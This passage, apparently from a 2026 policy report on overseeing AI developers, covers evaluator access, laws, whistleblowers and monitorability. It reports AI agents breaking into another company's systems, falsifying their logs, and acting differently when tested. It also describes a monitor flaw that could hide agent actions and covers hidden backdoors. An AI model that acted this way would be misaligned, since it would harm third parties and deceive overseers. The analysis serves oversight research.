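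In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had falsified the log. Every example the investigators found was a small experiment and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler forgeries. An inspector would therefore want a second record from a system the agents could not alter, just as an inspector of a training run compares its logs with power meter readings.

The amount of text was another obstacle. METR says that many of the 1,300 transcripts were longer than 2 million tokens. If that were the average length, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to finish them. The investigators had other AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably.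 METR saw no sign that the agents lied but was not confident that it would have noticed.

The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. The transcripts could help with some of this, but an investigator would have to ask the staff who let the test continue in June why they did so.

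### Yampolskiy's argument that full monitoring is impossible

Yampolskiy (2023) argues in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence* that no one can fully monitor advanced AI, whatever tools they use. He defines monitoring as a function *M*: *I* → *P*(*U*), where *I* is the set of inputs a system could receive, *U* is the set of advanced capabilities it might show, and *P*(*U*) contains every possible combination of those capabilities. This definition is demanding because the monitor must accurately predict in advance which combination could appear for each input. With 20 possible capabilities, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million.

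Yampolskiy's main premise is that large models have abilities that stay hidden until someone gives them the right input. Some researchers reply that smaller models already have early forms of these abilities, which a test could find. Yampolskiy answers that this does not help with abilities nobody thinks to test for. He seems right, but a monitor may care about only a few dangerous abilities and can search for those thoroughly.

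He also argues that a system can behave well until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating, or whenever it detects an observer. He compares this to Volkswagen programming its engines to reduce emissions only during tests. Apollo and OpenAI measured a rise in test awareness, which makes this premise more credible, although a model can recognise a test without planning to deceive the tester.

Yampolskiy also argues that full access to the model would not solve the problem. He cites a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier that no efficient test can find, even with access to the classifier's code. This is a serious problem for anyone inspecting a hostile state's model, but the proof does not show that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors by accident.

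Another premise is that some systems are so complex that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. Yampolskiy adds that an observer would have to stop a system from learning to assess it. Developers largely avoid this by testing a checkpoint while training continues, though the results then describe a slightly older model. A model that keeps learning after release would need repeated tests.

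The last main premise concerns the monitor. People are too slow to follow an advanced AI in real time, and a weaker AI may not understand it. A more capable AI might, but then someone would have to monitor that AI too. METR's difficulties with its own analysis agents are a mild example of this problem. Yampolskiy's other arguments are weaker. One is that nobody can observe whether an AI has conscious experiences, but a monitor does not need to know that to measure whether the AI can hack a server.

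Together these premises make a good case that nobody can guarantee the safety of a large training run. But a monitor that misses most warning signs can still be useful. If it detects 30 percent of minor incidents, and ten minor incidents come before a serious one, the chance of at least one warning is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent, provided each detection is independent. If the same weakness affects every detection, the monitor may miss all ten, which is a reason to combine methods that fail in different ways.

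Yampolskiy suggests partial measures, such as keeping a full history of an AI's thoughts and actions and having AIs check one another. He also quotes Alexey Turchin's point that an AI cannot hide its thoughts before it decides to hide them, so the decision itself may be visible. If developers keep the records, they can search them again with better tools, as OpenAI did with its old training logs.

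Yampolskiy warns that people who find a problem in a model may not know how to fix it. They can still stop using the model. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. A treaty could similarly require developers to pause when a specified test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, even though it could not sensibly require proof that a model has no hidden ones.

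### What an outsider can see

Without the developer's consent, an outsider can test only released products, and can measure activity inside them only if the weights are public. The outsider cannot access unreleased checkpoints, their chains of thought or the company's logs.

Tests of a released product can also give the wrong impression of what happens inside the company. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into off-limits systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software from its products. An outsider testing the product could easily have concluded that the problem was negligible. Such a test also would not have covered the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack.

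The public learned about that model because its agents attacked another company, which kept its own logs and published what it found. Even so, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. Five days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's detailed account with OpenAI's brief one. If the agents had stayed on OpenAI's machines, no other company would have had logs to publish. Regulators might not have heard about it either, since The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to a model used only internally.

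METR could read the agents' reasoning only because OpenAI agreed to let it. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the published report.

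## What can auditors and evaluators learn inside a company?

A developer that lets outsiders in still decides how much to show them. It might answer their questions, let them test an unreleased model, or let them work alongside its staff. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one attempt to standardise these levels of access, a framework with four "AI Assurance Levels". The framework comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who previously worked at OpenAI. The table below divides access more simply, by what the outsider gets to see.

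| What the outsider gets | A claim this can test | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Published statements | The company released a safety report when it promised to | Whether the report omits bad results |
| Answers to questions | The company's explanation fits its documents | Whether the answers are true |
| Use of the model | The model can find a certain kind of security flaw | How it acquired the ability, and whether it is hiding others |
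| Weights, checkpoints, training data and logs | Training did not reward the model for cheating | Which managers knew of a problem, and what they decided |
| Staff, messages and decisions | The company followed its own safety rules | Anything that staff neither wrote down nor mention |

Published statements can be very long and still leave out what matters. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei, the company's chief executive, conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A careful reader may notice that two reports contradict each other, but cannot notice a test that neither mentions. An assessor who can question the company can at least ask what was left out. The company might lie, or the person who answers might not know, but a written answer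 commits the company to a statement that later evidence could disprove.

Most outside evaluation has consisted of using the model. Evaluators can learn more when companies give them versions that the public never sees. In a pilot from February to March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model on the answers. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind staff describing an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

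Even a perfectly secret test cannot show why a model behaves as it does. If a model lets people shut it down in 99 percent of tests, the developer may have made it generally cooperative, or may have trained it on scenarios that closely resemble the tests. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, argues that the only way to tell which is to examine the training data and logs, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

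Safety rules, though, are mostly about what people do. A company might promise to stop a test after a serious security alert. Its logs would show whether the test continued after an alert, as OpenAI's did in June. To tell whether the company broke its promise, an assessor would also need to know who judged how serious the alert was, what they knew and who decided to carry on. That information is in messages, meeting notes and people's memories. Outsiders can check a few rules without it, such as a promise to publish a report before a release, but they need access to staff and decisions to check most rules about work inside the company.

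### Amodei's pledge and Anthropic's first choice

On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give outsiders this highest level of access without waiting for its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up, and that embedded evaluators would make a commitment to do so verifiable. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models.

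Under the terms reported in Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, entry badges, company computers and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They would talk directly to employees and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but could not cut a finding just because it was unfavourable.

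Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that giving evaluators employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators have similar access but less authority, because Anthropic picks them itself, whereas a bank supervisor answers to a regulator that the bank did not choose and cannot dismiss.

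Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and the choice drew immediate criticism. Under the plan described in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, Faculty would test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

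Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture the previous December, along with plans to train about 30,000 of the firm's staff on Claude, Anthropic's model. One part of Accenture therefore helps sell the product that another part is supposed to assess, and a damaging assessment could cost the firm money. On the day of the Faculty announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what makes an evaluator independent. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions are that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings.

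Accenture clearly fails the condition about other business, because it has a commercial partnership with Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture plans to evaluate other developers too, but working for OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, would not solve the problem. Accenture announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

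Anthropic also pays Faculty directly for its work, though AFP reports that Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Companies pay their financial auditors directly too, but those auditors work to legal standards, which they can cite when a client objects to a finding.

### The dispute over publication

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

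Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports. Its standard practice was to remove confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

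Some information is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose a developer rewards its model for finishing tasks quickly, and this teaches the model to cheat. The reward formula may be very valuable to a competitor, but it also explains the cheating. Readers of a report that omits the formula could learn that the model cheats, but not whether the developer has fixed the cause.

Anthropic announced more generous terms on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these redactions without revealing the redacted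 material.

The METR team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share details when the stakes justify it. Sharing those details could matter because an evaluator who does not know that a model has a looped design may trust its chain of thought too much.

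Other evaluators have less access than METR. In the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR has similar publication rights plus employee-like access. Reuters reports that Anthropic's other partnerships were at an early stage with more limited terms, so Faculty, the first embedded evaluator it named, had less access than METR.

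### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them and their devices never left the building.

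The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI's published figure for how much traffic its monitor covers would not have revealed such a flaw. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

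On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for what it called the first phase of embedded assessments. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | Question | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, reinforcement learning logs and flagged behaviour | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can interview |
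| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, logs and monitoring records from that run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests after training good enough? | The tests, their results, selected models and safety documents | No public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training? | The models' internal activity | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

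Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two reports. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion. An evaluator with access only to the models could begin to check the claim about tests. Checking the claim about training requires the data and rewards, and checking the claim about internal use requires OpenAI's logs. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see reinforcement learning runs, with their reasoning and rewards where available, and can send its own prompts to intermediate checkpoints.

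OpenAI limits this access to agreed claims, models and periods. It can withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely for being unfavourable. Similarly, it can ask Apollo to remove evidence from a report because it is confidential, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Readers may then see a conclusion without the evidence for it, although Apollo can explain how the gap affects its conclusions.

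Interviews have an additional condition, called attestation in the agreement. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety check to meet a deadline. Apollo can report the skipped check if the logs show that it never ran, but if the engineer's statement is the only evidence of the motive, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also gives the company a say over whether Apollo can publish evidence that logs cannot replace.

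Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI decides who is on the approved list. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Suppose 300 employees do relevant work, ten of them know about a hidden problem, and the list has 30 names. A list drawn at random would have about a two in three chance of including at least one of the ten, but the chance could be zero if a manager who knew about the problem chose the names.

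The other agreements are narrower or shorter. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, has six weeks. It and OpenAI intend to follow up with about eight more weeks in early 2027 on how test results inform decisions to release a model, which would bring Transluce closer to checking the company's conduct. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitors, but they haven't agreed on its scope. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help OpenAI debug its training runs and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks much like contract work. It could well make the models safer, but it does little to inform outsiders because its main readers are OpenAI's researchers.

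### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, calls METR's assignment extremely narrow. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour, and Mowshowitz notes that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise.

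Mowshowitz's most important objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Checking this was the first duty on Amodei's list and is the reason for giving evaluators employee-level access.

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and have a process for getting company statements about what they learn informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary document that Altman and other executives had signed in September.

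The critics are right that the assessors do not have the promised employee-like access, since they have no Slack and need permission to discuss their work with most colleagues. But OpenAI is giving them checkpoints, rewards and monitoring records, which very few people outside a frontier developer have ever seen. Because it has given them much more access to its technical records than to its staff's conversations, they may learn a lot about how its models behave but much less about how its managers behave.

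Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to the pledge, but thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* concludes that neither company provides full employee-like access, partly because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

### Can evaluators stay independent?

Evaluators can depend on a company without taking its money. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but it gets free use of their products and access to unreleased models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's disclosure that this "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with such staff. AFP reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser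 on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and employees.

METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of METR's report on the Hugging Face incident in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that, apart from the confidential information OpenAI redacted, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that a worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redacting. A company can therefore influence a report without having a veto, because the evaluators want it and its competitors to keep inviting them.

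Similar arrangements apply to routine tests. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid, but that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this, which at least lets readers take it into account. Several evaluators now follow AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which they publish the conditions of an evaluation and their conflicts of interest.

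AEF-1 disclosures also show how little time evaluators get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra's biological abilities before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, then got only four days, while the standard describes 20 as often the minimum for an independent evaluation. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Embedded evaluators can avoid this rush if they follow a model throughout its training, which is a good reason to embed them even where their access is incomplete.

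A company may have too few evaluators to audit it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, while large banks have teams of resident examiners. If a company's staff produced 100,000 relevant messages and documents a day and six evaluators each read 500 of them, they would read 3 percent of the material. They could search the rest, but only for problems they had thought of.

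Krell is right that six people cannot certify that a company is safe, but the summer pilot at OpenAI shows that even two researchers can find serious flaws in three weeks. A small team's review is therefore much more informative when it finds problems than when it finds none.

Hiring more evaluators would make it harder to keep them independent. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the companies during their career. A rule against all personal ties could therefore exclude most qualified evaluators. It would be more realistic to require evaluators to disclose their ties, ban them from holding financial stakes in the companies, and use several competing evaluators.

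### What can the law require?

Developers can refuse an evaluator access, but the law requires them to answer a regulator that has the power to demand information. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk, and their developers must also evaluate them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

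Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents and, if they prove insufficient, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, possibly with access to source code. Legally, this gives the Commission much of what OpenAI is showing its assessors. But it does not put anyone inside the company who could notice which documents to request, and the rules may not cover models that a company uses only internally. NPR notes that the Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it.

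California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. Its main duties fall on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release each new model, a report on it. The report must state how far outside evaluators were involved, even if none were. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, and to report incidents to the state within 72 hours.

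A published framework is useful only if the company follows it. Mowshowitz claims that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate policy that it treats as the real one. He offers this as a warning about how easily companies could game required reports. An embedded evaluator could check the claim by comparing both documents with what staff do.

Lawmakers have also considered regulating the auditors. In their original 2025 versions, California's AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers. These measures would do little to protect auditors if companies could still choose their own auditors and limit what those auditors see.

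The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much weaker than these laws. President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and Reuters notes that it does not specify how the reviews should work. OpenAI can therefore plausibly claim that its four narrow agreements fulfil the accord, and a company that gave a friendly consultant a week with a finished model might claim the same.

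In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei now proposes a law whose five elements include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also told NPR that evaluators need a legal mandate because the companies currently "have all the bargaining power". A mandate could set the length of an evaluation and the grounds for redaction, and give evaluators the right to interview any employee in private. Evaluators now have to negotiate these terms with each company. A mandate would not immediately supply the evaluators, however, as the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes independent verification of AI companies and who also spoke to NPR.

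## What can whistleblowers and intelligence services reveal?

Whistleblowers and intelligence services can supply evidence even when the monitored party refuses to cooperate. By contrast, an embedded evaluator needs the company's permission, and a regulator can demand documents only if it has some idea of what to ask for.

### What insiders know

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Sam Altman on 29 October, and the letter cites The New York Times.

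OpenAI's logs show that the tests ran and that alerts went off, but not that someone had predicted the problem or that managers had put a release date ahead of the warning. The lawmakers add that OpenAI did not mention the warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier congressional letter.

Intent is equally hard to measure, since harmful and beneficial training use the same hardware. Someone who attended planning meetings may know whether a company wants its model to repair security flaws or exploit them. Insiders can also describe concealment, such as a second set of logs or an undeclared building, which can save inspectors much searching. In the earlier example of a country with 5,000 large industrial buildings, satellite analysts had about 100 candidates for a hidden AI site, and a technician who had installed the chips could identify the right one.

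An insider's account still needs confirmation. Most employees see only part of a project and may misunderstand decisions made elsewhere, and someone with a grudge may exaggerate. A monitor also cannot choose when insiders come forward, so their silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

The chance that someone will reveal a secret project depends partly on how many people know about it. Suppose *n* people understand the secret and each has a probability *q* of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 1 percent, the chance is about 40 percent for 50 people and more than 99.9 percent for 1,000. If *q* is 0.01 percent, it is 0.5 percent for 50 people and about 10 percent for 1,000. A secret project can therefore protect itself by telling fewer people what the work is for, or by deterring them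 from talking.

### The price of speaking

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, risking nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

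Employees may also fear that if they raise concerns, their employer will fire them and give another reason. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protections, argue that retaliation is nearly impossible to prove and that everyone still at the company takes this as a warning.

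Some people reduce the risk by resigning before they speak out. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that David Robinson, a key figure in OpenAI's safety systems team, quit in September and wrote a highly critical article in The Atlantic. Others speak out in groups too large for a company to dismiss easily. In July, more than 1,000 staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. But such a letter can include only what all the signatories know and are willing to say publicly, so it is unlikely to reveal the location of a secret data centre.

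Financial rewards could offset some of what whistleblowers lose. US securities law gives them 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects in large cases. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so the same share would be at most $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo put at risk. A share of an EU fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover could be much larger, but the EU does not offer whistleblowers a share.

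### What the law protects

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Office channel | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Open since November 2025, with protection from retaliation since August 2026 | Pending in early November 2026 |
| Who can report | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | People with a professional connection to a model developer | Current and former employees and contractors |
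| What they can report | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the EU AI Act | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law and substantial dangers to the public |
| Who can receive the report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to act | The AI Office | The company or the federal government |

SB 53 treats a danger as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues consider this threshold too high. It doesn't apply when an employee reports that the company has broken SB 53 itself, for instance by ignoring the safety framework it published. SB 53 also limits who can report, which may matter more. An engineer who installs chips, for example, would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports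 of illegal conduct. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The EU AI Office opened its whistleblower channel on 24 November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions without learning who they are. EU law generally makes an employer prove that a dismissal had nothing to do with the report. A researcher in San Francisco can use the channel, but would probably struggle to enforce European employment rights against an American company.

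Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. It would protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the danger breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would protect someone who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and told a government body. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes with whistleblowers into private arbitration, where the public would not hear about them.

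Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November and noted that it offers whistleblowers no financial reward.

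None of these measures clearly protects an employee who takes a concern to an outside safety researcher. Yet outside researchers may be best able to judge whether the concern is serious, and OpenAI's dismissals in October were over this kind of contact.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang in simultaneous meetings. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company began its investigation after a September article about the design of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside researcher about the internal designs of its models. Constantin identifies him as Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff called the three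 into meetings a week before the firings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with the outside researcher.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that he believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

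Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing intellectual property, and the researchers' joint letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Wang says OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she says she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by whistleblower advocates, Wang says she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

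OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired repeatedly violated clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that their conduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said they had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the researchers that the whole industry should commit to keeping models monitorable.

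The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. The disappearing messages prove little, since people use them for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks, and any deleted messages might have helped either side. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it.

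To test that possibility, an investigator would have to learn how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules. The 20 lawmakers sought similar information when they asked what the three had shared, why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. In at least one similar case, in April 2024, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

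The whistleblower clauses in SB 53 might not help the three researchers even if their account is true. METR and Greenblatt are not public authorities, so they are not among the recipients the law lists for whistleblower reports. The warnings the researchers gave their own managers could qualify, but the researchers would first have to show that those warnings concerned a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

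Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who talk to outsiders now have more cause to worry about their jobs. This could weaken OpenAI's embedded assessments, which partly rely on staff speaking candidly. Balesni says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. According to thezvi, Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Logs cannot capture such an exchange, and current employees might not tell an assessor about it.

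### Soviet knowledge of the Manhattan Project

The Soviet Union learned about the Allied atomic bomb almost entirely from people. By the autumn of 1941, agents in London had passed on a secret British report that judged a uranium bomb feasible. In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, volunteered information in 1944. In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Fuchs was a committed communist, and Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly.

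Soviet scientists tested a close copy of the bomb on 29 August 1949, and this time instruments revealed the secret. A US aircraft collected radioactive debris over the North Pacific on 3 September. The CIA had recently judged 1953 the most likely year for a first Soviet test.

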